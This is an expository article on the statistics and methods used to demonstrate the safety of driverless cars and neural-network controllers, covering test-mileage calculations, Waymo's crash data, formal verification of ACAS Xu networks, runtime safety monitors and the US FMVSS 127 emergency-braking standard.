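If a car drives n miles without a failure, engineers can claim with 95% confidence that its failure rate is below about 3/n per mile. This rule of three also applies to other repeated trials. If a car brakes correctly in 100 randomly chosen tests, engineers can claim with the same confidence that it fails in fewer than about 3% of such cases. The 95% is not the probability that the car is safe, but means that a car with a failure rate of 3% or more would have less than a 5% chance of passing all 100 tests.

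In *Driving to Safety* (2016), Kalra and Paddock of RAND, an American research organisation, applied this formula to driverless cars. They started from the 2013 US death rate of 1.09 per 100 million miles. To show that their rate is no higher, driverless cars would have to cover 275 million miles without a death, which would take a fleet of 100 cars 12.5 years of driving day and night at 25 miles per hour. Reported injuries are about 70 times as common as deaths, so showing the same for injuries would take 3.9 million miles without an injury.

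A single death raises the requirement to about 435 million miles. If m is the number of deaths expected at the human rate, the chance of seeing no more than one is e⁻ᵐ(1 + m), which falls to 5% when m is 4.74. A second death raises the requirement to about 578 million miles.

Cars that caused half as many deaths per mile as human drivers would probably fail this test. They would average 1.5 deaths in 275 million miles and have only a 22% chance of causing none. Kalra and Paddock also calculated how far a fleet would have to drive to show that its death rate was 20% below the human rate. To have an 80% chance of detecting that improvement, the fleet of 100 cars would have to drive about 11 billion miles, which would take 518 years. Yet a 20% reduction in US road deaths would have saved more than 6,500 lives in 2013.

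### A billion hours in the air

Aviation sets a much stricter target, commonly requiring critical airliner systems to fail catastrophically less than once in a billion flight hours. *Validation of Ultra-High Dependability for Software-based Systems* (Littlewood and Strigini, 1993) explains why this isn't excessive. In a fleet of 1,000 aircraft that fly for 30 years, a system that just meets the target still has about a 10% chance of failing catastrophically at least once, and each aircraft has many such systems.

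By the rule of three, engineers would need three billion hours without a failure to demonstrate that rate. Butler and Finelli, in *The Infeasibility of Quantifying the Reliability of Life-Critical Real-Time Software*, used a target ten times as strict, a one-in-a-billion chance of failure on a ten-hour flight. They calculated how long testers would wait, on average, to see a single failure:

| Copies on test | Average wait for the first failure |
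|---|---|
| 1 | 1,141,550 years |
| 10 | 114,155 years |
| 100 | 11,415 years |
| 10,000 | 114 years |

Littlewood and Strigini reached a similar conclusion by asking how long a system is likely to keep working. For an observer who starts with no opinion about its reliability, the chance that a system will run for another t hours after t₀ hours without failure is

t₀ / (t₀ + t)

When t equals t₀, the chance is one half, so after 1,000 hours without failure, this observer can give the system only an even chance of running another 1,000 without failure. To give it an even chance of running a billion hours without failure, the observer would need to have already seen it do so for a billion hours.

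Extrapolating from the improvement developers see as they fix faults can still leave an impractical amount of testing. Butler and Finelli tried this with an experimental program whose probability of failure per input fell from 98% after the first repair to 0.08% after the sixth. If the trend continued, the program would meet the aviation target after 23 repairs, but the last of those faults would take about 340,000 years to appear.

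Repairs bring smaller and smaller gains because the faults that cause the most failures tend to appear first. In data from large IBM systems that Littlewood and Strigini cite, about a third of the faults would each cause an error only about once in 5,000 years of operation. A repair can also introduce a new fault, so *The Problems of Assessing Software Reliability* (Littlewood, 2000) recommends the cautious approach of treating repaired safety-critical software as a new program and counting only the failure-free operation since the last fix.

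Testing can be enough when the target is modest and the system acts only occasionally. A nuclear reactor's shutdown system, for example, has to work only when something else goes wrong. To show with 99% confidence that it fails in no more than one demand in 10,000, engineers must run about 46,000 simulated demands without a failure. According to Littlewood, engineers ran such a test on the protection software for Sizewell B, a nuclear power station in England.

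### Why software can't go in the oven

Parts manufacturers also have to show low failure rates, but they can speed up the test, for example by ageing a brake controller's electronics in an oven. Kalra and Paddock give the example of curtain airbags, which engineers can test in a laboratory across a range of temperatures and impacts because they can define and recreate the conditions in which an airbag has to work.

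Software has no stress like heat that engineers can increase to speed up testing. Littlewood and Strigini point out that software failures come from particular combinations of events, not from too much of some identifiable stress. Engineers can double the traffic in a simulation, but they have no law for converting an hour of heavy traffic into an equivalent number of ordinary miles. Importance sampling provides such a conversion, but only if their model of traffic is right.

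Running software faster than it runs in service can shorten testing when inputs normally arrive far apart. Butler and Finelli calculate that if a program receives one input a month in service and testers can feed it ten a second, seeing one failure at the aviation target rate would take an average of 16 days. Flight-control software already receives ten or more inputs a second, so there is little idle time to remove. The same is true of a driving system that processes camera images many times a second.

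### What the engineers believed before the test

The calculations so far treat the car as a complete unknown, although nobody would put a driverless car on the road without some reason to think it was safe. Zhao, Salako and colleagues (2020), in *Assessing Safety-Critical Systems from Operational Testing*, use Bayesian statistics to combine that earlier confidence with the miles driven. In terms of odds, the calculation is

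odds after driving = odds before × (chance that a good car has no deaths) / (chance that a bad car has no deaths)

Suppose engineers are 90% confident, before any road testing, that their car is at least 100 times safer than human drivers. Those are odds of 9 to 1, and they need 19 to 1 to be 95% confident that the car is at least as safe as a human. Driving 69 million miles without a death is just enough. A car 100 times safer than a human would have about a 99% chance of that record, while a car slightly worse than a human would have about a 47% chance. The record is slightly more than twice as likely with the safer car, so it raises the odds to about 19 to 1.

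Zhao and colleagues call their method conservative Bayesian inference. A standard Bayesian calculation needs a probability for every possible death rate, and most people would have to make up nearly all of them. In the conservative version, engineers state only what they can justify, such as the 90%, and then calculate the least favourable set of probabilities that fits. With no deaths so far, the least favourable case is that a good car only just meets the engineers' goal and a bad one is only just worse than a human driver, which makes the two as hard as possible to tell apart.

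The method doesn't always reduce the required mileage. Engineers who start with only 10% confidence need 476 million miles, well above Kalra and Paddock's 275 million. A death also raises the requirement more, because an extremely safe car would be very unlikely to have caused one. To show a rate of about 0.41 deaths per 100 million miles after one death, engineers with 90% initial confidence need 3.9 billion miles, compared with 1.15 billion in a Bayesian calculation that starts with every rate equally likely.

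Much therefore depends on whether anyone can justify the 90%. At 95%, the engineers would not need to do any test driving. Zhao and colleagues suggest drawing on simulations, the record of similar systems, and simple safety functions that engineers can verify by conventional methods. A record of similar systems provides only limited support. Littlewood and Strigini show that if a developer's last n products all met their target, and nothing else is known, the probability that the next one will is (n + 1)/(n + 2). The developer would need eight successes in a row to reach 90%, and no developer has a record of eight driverless cars, each shown to be 100 times safer than a human driver.

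Kalra and Paddock calculated that a fleet of 100 cars would need 400 years to drive the 8.8 billion miles required to measure, to within 20%, a death rate close to the human one. In a mailing-list discussion, the software researcher Derek Jones criticised the assumption of only 100 cars. He argued that 100,000 cars, each driven for an hour on 250 days a year, would cover the distance in 14 years. Strigini (2025), in *Autonomous Vehicle Safety*, answered that Kalra and Paddock were asking how to show that a car is safe enough before allowing mass operation, not whether a car already in mass operation has proved safe. He accepted that conditions never stay as constant as the calculation assumes, but thought the calculation still useful for exposing overconfident claims.

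### What 271 million miles show

Waymo's fleet is now large enough to provide evidence on Strigini's second question. Waymo reports that its cars had driven 271.3 million miles without a human driver by the end of June 2026, in Phoenix, Los Angeles, Austin, Atlanta and the San Francisco Bay Area. It compares their crashes with those of human drivers in the same areas, regardless of who was at fault:

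| Worst outcome of the crash | Waymo, per million miles | Human benchmark, per million miles | Difference |
|---|---|---|---|
| Any reported injury | 0.67 | 3.77 | 82% lower |
| Airbag deployed in any vehicle | 0.29 | 1.61 | 82% lower |
| Serious injury or death | 0.01 | 0.21 | 95% lower |

The rates and differences imply about 183 injury crashes where human drivers would have had about 1,024. Chance makes little difference with counts this large, so if the benchmark is right, the 95% confidence interval for the reduction is narrow, from about 79% to 85%. For serious injuries, the counts are about three and 58. Although three is a small count, the interval still runs from about 85% to 99%.

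The estimates have been fairly stable. A peer-reviewed study by Waymo researchers, covering 56.7 million miles, found 85% fewer crashes with suspected serious injuries, according to eWeek's *Waymo’s Safety Stats Are So Good*. A later Waymo update put the reduction in crashes with serious or fatal injuries at 92%. These figures are not independent, because each new total includes most or all of the earlier miles.

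Waymo collected and analysed these data itself, but it publishes the mileage, the crash list and the benchmarks so that others can repeat the calculation. Its figures count crashed Waymo vehicles, so the human benchmark should also count crashed vehicles per mile, not crashes per mile. An average police-reported crash involves 1.8 vehicles, so comparing Waymo's figures with human crashes per mile would make Waymo look almost twice as bad as it should.

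Insurance claims provide a partly separate check. Waymo cites a study of 25 million miles, then still under peer review, that the insurer Swiss Re led in collaboration with Waymo. It found 88% fewer property damage claims and 92% fewer bodily injury claims than for human drivers overall. Compared with drivers of recent models, which have better safety equipment, the reductions were 86% and 90%.

### Are there enough miles to judge deaths?

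Waymo has almost reached the 275 million miles in Kalra and Paddock's calculation, but that figure applies only to a fleet with no deaths. In January 2025 a speeding car in San Francisco hit a group of stopped vehicles, including an empty Waymo, and a person in another vehicle died. The Waymo did not cause the crash, but Waymo's comparison includes crashes regardless of fault, so this death counts. With one death, the fleet would need at least 435 million miles by the same calculation.

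The national death rate isn't the right benchmark for this fleet either, because it includes motorcycles, lorries and freeways, and counts deaths rather than vehicles involved in fatal crashes. Waymo has published more suitable benchmarks but says it hasn't driven far enough for a statistically significant comparison, so it doesn't report fatal crashes separately.

The answer may come soon if the cars are much safer than human drivers. Suppose they reduce deaths by 80%, about the same as their reduction in injury crashes, and the national death rate is a reasonable benchmark. Over 578 million miles, human drivers would average 6.3 deaths and the cars 1.3. Two deaths or fewer would show with 95% confidence that the cars were safer, and they would have about an 87% chance of that result. Waymo has reported driving over four million miles a week, so it could reach 578 million in about another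 year and a half. If the cars were only 20% safer, driving the 11 billion miles needed to show it would take more than 50 years at that rate.

### Testing the assumptions

Waymo combines the miles from all its software releases, although Littlewood's cautious rule would restart the count after every repair. The company points out that splitting the data would make each comparison less certain and that most of the miles are recent. Zhao and colleagues calculated how much more testing a new version could need. Suppose the old version has driven 69 million miles without a death, just enough for the 95% claim. If engineers are certain that the new version is no worse, it needs no further testing. If they are 99% sure, it needs another 19 million miles, and if they are 80% sure, another 170 million. The same calculation applies to a move to a new city.

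Waymo's fleet is large enough to test a single release's rate of serious-injury crashes. Human drivers have 0.21 such crashes per million miles, so about 14 million miles without one would support the claim that the release is no worse than human drivers. The fleet can cover that distance in less than four weeks, although by then the release is already carrying passengers. To test the rate of deaths, the fleet would have to keep the same software for well over a year, and even then a single death could make the result inconclusive.

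Human crash rates vary widely by location, with benchmarks of 1.95 injury crashes per million miles in Phoenix and 6.71 in San Francisco. Waymo adjusts its benchmarks to reflect the parts of each city where its cars drive most, because crashes are more common in dense areas. The adjustment is reasonable, and Waymo's lower crash rate doesn't depend entirely on it. Even if human drivers everywhere matched the Phoenix benchmark, Waymo's overall rate of injury crashes would still be 66% lower than theirs.

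The overall result doesn't establish that Waymo is safer than human drivers in each city. In Atlanta, Waymo had no serious-injury crashes in 8.6 million miles, a 100% reduction. But human drivers would have averaged only about 1.9 such crashes over that distance, so they would have had none about 15% of the time. In Los Angeles they would have averaged about ten, so having none there is much stronger evidence.

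The comparison also leaves out freeways, where Waymo says its mileage is still limited. Its injury record on city streets therefore doesn't measure how safely its cars handle a freeway lane closure, the situation that led California to ban them from freeways. None of the five cities has much snow. Crashes are more frequent late at night, but Waymo can't adjust for the time of day with the available data on human driving.

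The benchmark covers all human drivers, including drunk and distracted ones, so it suits estimating what would happen if Waymo replaced average driving, but not deciding whether a Waymo is safer than a sober, attentive driver. Waymo cars also sometimes travel empty, which leaves fewer people to injure. This can't explain the whole drop in injury crashes, because the airbags deploy whether or not anyone is inside, and crashes with deployed airbags fell by about the same proportion.

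Crash reporting is more complete for Waymo than for human drivers. US regulators require Waymo to report even minor crashes, while human drivers fail to report about 32% of injury crashes to the police. Waymo raises its human injury benchmark to account for these unreported crashes. Without that correction, its injury-crash rate would still be about 74% lower than the benchmark. Waymo doesn't correct the benchmarks for airbag deployments or serious injuries, which probably makes human drivers look safer than they are.

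A few missing records could matter more for serious injuries. Waymo classifies these crashes from police reports and marks a case as unknown if it can't obtain the report in time. If three unknown cases turned out to be serious, the count would rise from three to six and the reduction would fall from 95% to about 90%, which is still a large improvement. None of these problems seems big enough to reverse the result for injury crashes on city streets in these areas.

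### How a safe average can hide a repeated failure

Waymo cars can have far fewer injury crashes than human drivers and still repeatedly pass stopped school buses. Passing a bus without hitting anyone doesn't add to the crash count, even when it is dangerous.

Even a fault that injures people can barely affect a fleet's overall injury-crash rate if its trigger is rare. Suppose a situation occurs once in a million miles, the cars in a fleet fail every time they encounter it, and one failure in 100 injures somebody. Over 270 million miles, the fleet would fail about 270 times and cause about three injury crashes. If the fleet also had 180 other injury crashes, those three would raise its overall rate by less than 2%.

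The reduction in Waymo's crashes also varies by crash type. Injury crashes between vehicles at intersections are 96% below the human benchmark, but rear-end injury crashes are 48% below it. These counts include crashes in which another driver hit the Waymo, so they don't show which driver made the mistake.

A repeated fault also undermines the rule of three's assumption that miles are independent. One person driving into a closed lane reveals little about what other drivers will do, but cars that run the same software can all make the same mistake, as seven Waymo cars did in the Bay Area on 18 May 2026. Engineers may learn much less from a thousand miles through the same roadworks than from a thousand miles in varied conditions. If the roadworks are new, they may learn almost nothing from the fleet's earlier miles.

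Engineers can look for such faults by counting failures per encounter instead of per mile. If Waymo's cars handled 3,000 randomly chosen encounters with school buses correctly, the rule of three would support a failure rate below one in 1,000 for encounters like those. The fleet could collect that evidence in about a week at the rate Waymo reports meeting school buses. However, engineers can only use this method for situations they have thought to count.

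## Can a learned function be proved correct, or be guarded by one that can?

Engineers can count failures only in situations they have thought of, but a proof can also cover inputs that nobody has tested. A proof about a neural network shows that every input in a chosen set produces an output with a chosen property. A program searches the set for an input whose output lacks the property. Any such input is a counterexample that engineers can run and study, and showing that none exists proves the property.

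### Bounding a very small network

Consider a network with two inputs, x₁ and x₂, each between 0 and 1. It has two rectified units, which leave positive numbers unchanged and turn negative ones into 0:

h₁ = max(0, x₁ + x₂)

h₂ = max(0, x₁ − x₂)

The output is h₁ − h₂, and engineers want to prove that it never falls below −0.5. The simplest method, called interval bounds, computes the lowest and highest value of each quantity in turn. h₁ lies between 0 and 2 and h₂ between 0 and 1, so the output can't be lower than 0 − 1 = −1.

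That isn't enough to prove the property, although the property is true. The bound is too low because it combines h₁ = 0 with h₂ = 1, and no input produces both values. The first requires both inputs to be 0, and the second requires x₁ to be 1.

A second layer makes the bounds looser. Suppose it has the units g₁ = max(0, h₁ + h₂) and g₂ = max(0, h₁ − h₂), and the output is now g₁ − g₂:

| Quantity | Interval bounds | True range |
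|---|---|---|
| h₁ − h₂ (output with one layer) | −1 to 2 | 0 to 2 |
| g₁ | 0 to 3 | 0 to 2 |
| g₂ | 0 to 2 | 0 to 2 |
| g₁ − g₂ (output with two layers) | −2 to 3 | 0 to 2 |

The true range of the output is the same in both networks, but the interval has grown from 3 units wide to 5. At each layer, the method treats quantities as independent when they depend on the same inputs, and carries the resulting error into the next layer. After many layers, the bounds may be too wide to prove anything useful.

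Splitting the problem into cases removes the error. In the one-layer network, if x₁ is at least x₂, the output is 2x₂. Otherwise h₂ is 0 and the output is x₁ + x₂. Neither output can be negative, which proves the property. But each unit can double the number of cases, so a network with 300 units could have about 2 × 10⁹⁰ of them.

*On the Verification of ML Systems and Models* (Dolcetti, Arceri and colleagues) describes the resulting trade-off. Incomplete methods, such as interval bounds, handle large networks better but can raise false alarms. Complete methods give exact answers but can become impractically slow.

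### A collision-avoidance table in 45 networks

The best-known proofs about a learned function concern ACAS Xu, a system that helps unmanned aircraft avoid collisions. Every second, it either reports "clear of conflict" or advises a weak or strong turn to the left or right. Its designers calculated the best advisory for each situation in advance and stored the results in a table of more than 2 gigabytes. That size was a concern for certified aircraft computers, so researchers trained 45 networks to reproduce the table in less than 3 megabytes.

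Each network handles one combination of the previous advisory and the time until the aircraft lose vertical separation. Its five inputs are the distance and direction to the other aircraft (the intruder), the intruder's heading, and the speeds of both aircraft. The network has 300 rectified linear units and gives each of the five possible advisories a score. The system issues the advisory with the lowest score.

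In *Reluplex*, Katz, Barrett and colleagues (2017) checked ten properties of these networks. Their program extends the simplex algorithm, a standard way to solve linear constraints. While it searches for a counterexample, it lets some units break the rectifier rule and then repairs them. It splits a unit into cases only after repairing it several times. Often, after it had split about 10% of the units, the bounds were enough to resolve the rest without splitting.

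| Property | Networks checked | Result |
|---|---|---|
| Intruder distant and much slower: the score for "clear of conflict" stays below a set limit | 45 | Proved for 41, timed out for 4 |
| Same situation: "clear of conflict" never has the worst score | 36 | Proved for 1, violated by 35 |
| Intruder close ahead and approaching: never "clear of conflict" | 42 | Proved for all |
| Intruder close ahead, flying the same way but slower: never "clear of conflict" | 42 | Proved for all |
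| Four properties that each require a particular advisory in a particular region | 1 each | All proved |
| Large vertical separation: never a strong turn | 1 | Timed out |
| Large vertical separation after "weak left": only "weak left" or "clear of conflict" | 1 | Violated |

One of the proofs took 50 hours. The violation in the last row was a fault, because the network's output differed from the table it was meant to reproduce, and the researchers planned to retrain it. The 35 violations in the second row came from the networks' strong bias toward repeating their previous advisory, which the researchers decided was acceptable. They had specified a stricter property than they wanted, and a proof can't correct that kind of mistake.

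A proved property may also have little bearing on safety. The property in the third row applies when the intruder is 1,500 to 1,800 feet ahead and the two aircraft are flying almost directly at each other, each at 960 feet per second or more. If they were at the same altitude, they would meet in less than a second. A strong turn would move an aircraft only about 20 feet sideways in that time.

### From one advisory to a whole encounter

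To learn whether the system prevents collisions, researchers have to check a whole sequence of advisories and the movement of both aircraft. Bak and Tran (2022) did this in *Neural Network Compression of ACAS Xu Early Prototype is Unsafe* under favourable assumptions: the sensors were perfect, the aircraft obeyed every advisory immediately, and the intruder flew straight at a constant speed.

They rounded positions, speeds and headings before passing them to the networks, which left a finite number of inputs to run. They then started from every possible near collision, defined as two aircraft less than 500 feet apart with no vertical separation, and worked backwards one second at a time. At each step they kept only the earlier states in which the networks would have issued the advisory that led to the near collision. If a chain of these states reached back to a time when the intruder was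 still out of range, the system had failed to prevent the near collision.

The search usually found a failure in less than a minute, and the original networks also failed when Bak and Tran replayed the encounters without rounding. In one encounter, the aircraft was already moving out of the path of a faster one behind it when the system turned it back. In another, a few seconds before the near collision, the advisory switched from weak left to strong right when the measured angle to the intruder jumped from −180 to +180 degrees. These angles describe the same direction but lie at opposite ends of the network's input range.

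Not every failure was due to bad advice. In one case, a slow aircraft began to turn as soon as the intruder came within range but still couldn't get clear. The study also concerns an early prototype and doesn't show whether the original table would have done better.

Bak and Tran did prove the system safe when the aircraft carrying it flew at 1,000 to 1,200 feet per second. They checked 3.7 million cases in about 32 minutes. The proof applies only to the version with rounded inputs, but engineers could install that version.

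The backward search can find failures that random simulation misses. In 1.5 million random encounters without vertical movement, the networks failed about 17 times on average. In 150 million such encounters, none of the failures occurred when the system's own aircraft was flying faster than 452 feet per second, but the backward search found one at 882 feet per second.

### How large a network can the tools check?

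Researchers compare their proof tools every year in the International Verification of Neural Networks Competition. Ladner, Kaulen and colleagues (2026), in *The 7th International Verification of Neural Networks Competition (VNN-COMP 2026)*, report that the winning tool solved 3,164 of the 3,373 problems in the main track. It proved the property in 1,982 of them and found a counterexample in the other 1,182. The problems included these:

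| Task | Inputs | Parameters |
|---|---|---|
| Safety certificates for simple control systems | 2 to 6 | 1,000 to 4,000 |
| ACAS Xu | 5 | 13,000 |
| Sorting small photographs into 100 classes | 3,072 | 2.5 to 3.8 million |
| Classifying larger photographs | about 150,000 | 138 million |

SMIRK's pedestrian detector has about 7.5 million parameters, which falls within this range, but size is a poor guide to what the tools can prove. Some of the problems for the largest network allow only a single pixel to change. To include an object detector, researchers replaced the main part of a well-known one with a much smaller network. The 94% success rate also depends on which problems people submitted, and some submitters had removed the easy ones.

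The tools also make mistakes. The organisers recorded one answer from the winner that was wrong or lacked a valid counterexample, and 94 such answers from the tool in fourth place. The runner-up, which its developers built in two months with an AI coding assistant, gave none. Ladner and colleagues hope to eventually require each tool to produce a proof that a separate program can check.

### Why proofs about camera images claim less

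ACAS Xu suits formal proof because its inputs are a few physical quantities and people can state rules about them. An engineer can describe every case in which an intruder is close and straight ahead, but nobody can describe every image that contains a pedestrian. Engineers usually start instead from one labelled image, x, and try to prove that small changes to it don't change the network's answer. This property is called local robustness:

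if |x′ᵢ − xᵢ| ≤ ε for every pixel i, then the network gives x′ and x the same label

The calculation is easy for the simplified detector with 100,000 pixels, which seemed stable under random noise. Each weight is +0.01 or −0.01, so changing every pixel by up to ε can lower the total by at most 1,000ε. The total for the test image was 2, so the detection is certain not to change if ε is less than 0.002, about half of one brightness level out of 255.

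Researchers can train networks to be easier to verify. One competitor submitted several such networks for CIFAR-10, a standard set of small photographs in ten classes. With changes of up to 2 brightness levels per pixel, one classified 84% of the test images correctly, and the tool could prove robustness for 66%. For another, trained to withstand changes of up to 8 levels, the figures were 57% and 35%. Ordinary networks classify more than 95% of these photographs correctly. Dolcetti and colleagues cite this loss of accuracy as a reason such training is little used in practice.

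Eight brightness levels are about 3% of the range from black to white. Dusk or a reflective strip can change pixels by far more than that. A proof about a pedestrian in plain black clothes would therefore not cover the same pedestrian wearing reflective strips, the case in which the Honda and the Mazda failed to brake.

Another set of problems in the competition deals with camera movement, which matters more to a vehicle than arbitrary changes to pixels. The movements are tiny, such as a hundredth of a millimetre. At 50 km/h, a car with a camera recording 30 frames a second moves about 46 centimetres between frames, which is 46,000 times as far.

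Proofs can cover larger changes if a second network generates the images. In one example, researchers took a network that steers a taxiing aircraft by camera and joined it to an image generator. The generator's inputs are the aircraft's position across the taxiway, its heading and two numbers that represent changes in the surroundings. Because the combined network has only these four inputs, engineers can prove properties for a range of positions and headings. But the proof covers only images that the generator can produce. If the generator never produces images of a puddle on the taxiway, the proof doesn't show how the network would steer when there is one.

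### Guarding a function that nobody can prove

Engineers can instead leave the learned function unproved and limit the harm it can do. A runtime monitor is a simpler, separately verified function that watches a complex one as it runs and overrides it when it reaches a limit. Lui Sha and colleagues developed Simplex, an influential design of this kind, at Carnegie Mellon University in the 1990s. In Simplex, a complex controller normally runs the machine, and a simple, trusted one can take over. The monitor has to switch to the simple controller while that controller can still keep the machine safe.

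For example, a warehouse cart with a learned controller might have a top speed of 5 m/s and brakes that slow it at 2.5 m/s², so it needs 5 metres to stop from top speed. If a monitor measures the distance to the wall ten times a second, the cart can travel half a metre between measurements. The monitor therefore applies the brakes whenever the wall is 5.5 metres away or less. Provided the distance sensor and brakes work, the cart can't hit the wall, whatever the learned controller does.

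ASTM International set out a similar arrangement for unmanned aircraft in its standard F3269, published in 2017, and extended it to aircraft more generally in a 2021 revision. A safety monitor watches the aircraft while the complex function flies it, and a switch hands control to a recovery function if the aircraft approaches a set boundary. Developers have to show that the monitor, the switch and the recovery function are reliable enough given the harm that could result, and can then rely less on evidence about the complex function.

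### Pulling an F-16 away from the ground

The US Air Force's automatic ground-collision avoidance system shows that this approach can work, although the complex function it guards is a human pilot. The Air Force began fitting it to F-16 fighters in 2014, mainly to protect pilots who become disoriented or lose consciousness in hard turns.

The system continually predicts the path the aircraft would follow if it rolled upright and pulled up hard, and compares that path with a stored map of the terrain. If the path comes too close to the ground, the system takes control and carries out the manoeuvre. For example, an aircraft diving at 30 degrees at 200 metres per second loses 100 metres of height during a one-second roll. It then pulls up at 5 g, about 1 g of which offsets gravity, so it follows a curve with a radius of about a kilometre and loses another 137 metres before it levels out. The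 system therefore has to act at least 240 metres above the ground, plus a safety margin.

By the early 2020s, the Air Force and the manufacturer, Lockheed Martin, credited the system with saving at least ten pilots. In 2016, a trainee over Arizona passed out in a turn of more than 8 g, and the system pulled his aircraft out of the resulting dive. The count of rescues comes from organisations with an interest in the system, and it doesn't give a failure rate. But an unconscious pilot in a steep dive has little chance of surviving without help, so at least some of these rescues are hard to dispute.

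The designers gave avoiding the ground only third priority, after doing no harm and not interfering with the pilot, because pilots would switch off a system that kept interrupting them. They could let the system wait until the last moment to act because the hazard is unusually simple. The ground doesn't move, a map shows where it is, and pulling up is nearly always the right response. The system also doesn't depend on what the pilot sees, so the pilot's mistakes don't carry over to it.

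### Would a guardian work for a car?

*Perspectives on Safety for Autonomous Vehicles* proposes a similar guardian for automated vehicles, by analogy with branch prediction in computer processors. A processor's next instructions often depend on a result it hasn't finished calculating. It predicts the result from past behaviour and continues working, then discards that work if the prediction turns out to be wrong. Because a wrong prediction doesn't make the program's answers wrong, designers can make the predictor as fast as they like.

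Under the proposal, engineers would focus their safety work on the guardian, which the review calls a somewhat simpler problem. Regulators could set its limits and leave companies to improve the driving. The review acknowledges that existing guardians are somewhat ad hoc and that companies often add them to patch the latest fault in the learned function.

The analogy fails in two respects. A processor always gets the right answer a moment later and can undo a wrong guess, but a car may never get the right answer and can't undo a collision. Even processors don't undo everything. In 2018 researchers disclosed Spectre, a family of attacks that recover secret data from traces left by discarded guesses.

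A guardian could still greatly reduce the number of test miles needed. By the rule of three, a fleet would need about 275 million miles without a death to show that it was no worse than human drivers. If a guardian stopped 99% of the decisions that would otherwise have killed someone, 2.75 million miles without such a decision would support the same claim.

That calculation depends on how well the guardian performs when the driving function has failed. Suppose the driving function misses a pedestrian in one encounter out of 10,000, and the guardian misses one in 100. If the misses are independent, both miss the same pedestrian once in a million encounters. But if heavy rain or unusual clothing causes many of both systems' misses, the guardian might miss half of the pedestrians that the driving function misses. Both would then miss the same pedestrian once in 20,000 encounters, 50 times as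 often. Testing the guardian only on ordinary pedestrians would not reveal these shared failures.

The extreme case is a guardian that shares the driving function's perception. If it uses the same list of nearby objects, it can't brake for a pedestrian missing from that list, even if engineers have proved its code correct.

A guardian with its own simple sensor avoids that problem but may be unable to tell which objects matter. For example, one that used only SMIRK's radar would brake for every pedestrian and every traffic cone it detected in the car's path.

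Needless braking can cancel out much of a guardian's benefit. If a car made a dangerous decision once in a million miles, and its guardian caught nearly all of these but also braked hard for no reason once in 10,000 miles, the guardian would make about 100 needless stops for every useful one. If one needless stop in 100 led to a rear-end collision, the guardian would cause about as many collisions as it prevented, although they might be less severe.

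Strict physical limits cause the same trouble. On a motorway, a guardian that enforced the safe-distance rule with its more cautious braking value would keep overriding a car following at the customary two-second gap. Looser limits would reduce interventions but leave some dangerous situations unguarded.

The guardian also needs a safe action to take, and on a road, choosing one can depend on perception too. In October 2023, a driverless Cruise car in San Francisco hit a woman whom another car had knocked into its path. The Cruise car stopped, but its software had wrongly classified the crash as a side impact. The car then pulled over, as it was designed to do after a minor collision, and dragged her about 20 feet.

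Some dangerous decisions, such as passing a stopped school bus, may not break any physical limit, so a guardian that checks only speeds and distances would allow them. To enforce the law, the guardian would have to recognise the bus and its flashing lights, which again requires learned perception.

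## What evidence do standards and regulators now ask for?

A guardian that recognises school buses would also need evidence that it is safe, and somebody would have to decide how much evidence is enough. Regulators can do this in two main ways. They can set a fixed performance test, in which the car must achieve a stated result under stated conditions, or they can ask the developer for a safety case. A safety case is a structured argument, backed by evidence, that the car is acceptably safe for a stated use.

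### A braking decision tested like a brake

The United States chose a fixed test for automatic emergency braking. NHTSA issued Federal Motor Vehicle Safety Standard 127 (FMVSS 127) in May 2024 and defended it against carmakers' objections that November in *Federal Motor Vehicle Safety Standards Automatic Emergency Braking Systems for Light Vehicles* (2024). The system must work at any speed between 10 and 145 km/h when the car is about to hit a vehicle ahead, and between 10 and 73 km/h for a pedestrian. Testers check it on a track at up to 100 km/h. The car fails if it touches the target vehicle or the pedestrian dummy in any run.

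This pass criterion doesn't require a definition of an "imminent" collision, which SMIRK's designers had to write. NHTSA left the word undefined in the general requirement and removed it from the test for vehicles ahead, because each test sets up a crash that will happen unless the car brakes. Testers check whether the car hit something, so they don't have to judge when it should have started braking.

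Carmakers asked NHTSA to let a vehicle pass an FMVSS 127 test with five successful runs out of seven, since the US brake standard also allows repeated stops. NHTSA replied that the brake standard allows them because human test drivers normally need three or four stops to achieve the brakes' best performance. No human operates the brakes in the FMVSS 127 tests, and a robot presses the pedal in those that require it.

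Requiring all seven runs to succeed, rather than five out of seven, makes a large difference for a detector that works most of the time. A car that hits the dummy in one run out of five on average has about an 85% chance of at least five good runs out of seven, but only a 21% chance of seven. Even seven good runs are weak evidence, because they rule out, with 95% confidence, only failure rates above about 35% in the same conditions.

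The Alliance for Automotive Innovation, the carmakers' trade group, also objected that tyre grip varies. It cited a test surface whose friction coefficient fell from about 0.98 at 2 °C to 0.92 at 50 °C, and said such variations could change the stopping distance by 2.5 to 3 metres. NHTSA answered that the standard limits the test conditions and that manufacturers decide how much margin to leave. Leaving a margin works for grip, because a car that normally stops four metres short of the dummy will still stop before hitting it if the stopping distance grows by three metres. It is less clear what margin would protect a car whose detector occasionally misses the dummy.

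A pass shows that the sensors, the decision and the brakes worked together for that target, in that light, at that speed. The braking result carries over to lower speeds, but the detection result may not. NHTSA specifies the dummies, and the Honda CR-V earned a good rating with a standard dummy but later failed to slow for one in a reflective jacket. The standard also has no test between 100 and 145 km/h. Braking from 145 km/h takes about twice the distance as braking from 100 km/h, so the detector would have to recognise a stopped car from much further away.

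FMVSS 127 is much weaker on needless braking. It includes two tests for it, which NHTSA says are not comprehensive because nobody can list every situation the systems will face. Carmakers argued that the strict no-contact rule would lead them to build more sensitive systems, which would brake needlessly more often and cause rear-end crashes. NHTSA called this speculative because the carmakers had produced no data on the size of the increase. It plans to deal with needless braking through defect investigations and recalls. Manufacturers therefore have to avoid missed detections before they sell a car, but may discover many false alarms afterwards.

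The deadline for most manufacturers is 1 September 2029. In 2024 NHTSA thought this practicable, partly because the share of models that avoided a stationary car in every run at 70 km/h had risen from 10% to 56% in one model year. On 24 November 2026 it proposed moving the deadline to September 2031. Its announcement, *Trump’s Transportation Department Extends Automatic Emergency Braking Mandate by Two Years*, cites preliminary tests in which 2025 models had trouble consistently avoiding contact at high speed and in low light.

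The extension is still a proposal, and the public has 60 days from its formal publication to comment. National Law Review's *The Road Ahead for FMVSS 127* reports that the Alliance sued in January 2025 to overturn the standard and that the court paused the case the next month. It also cites NHTSA's estimate that the standard would save at least 360 lives a year. *Feds Want to Delay Critical Automatic Emergency Braking Tech in New Cars* (Perez, 2026) reports that Advocates for Highway and Auto Safety, a campaign group, called the delay unnecessary and found it odd that the government was meanwhile speeding up the approval of driverless cars, which also rely on automatic braking.

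### Claims, evidence and doubts

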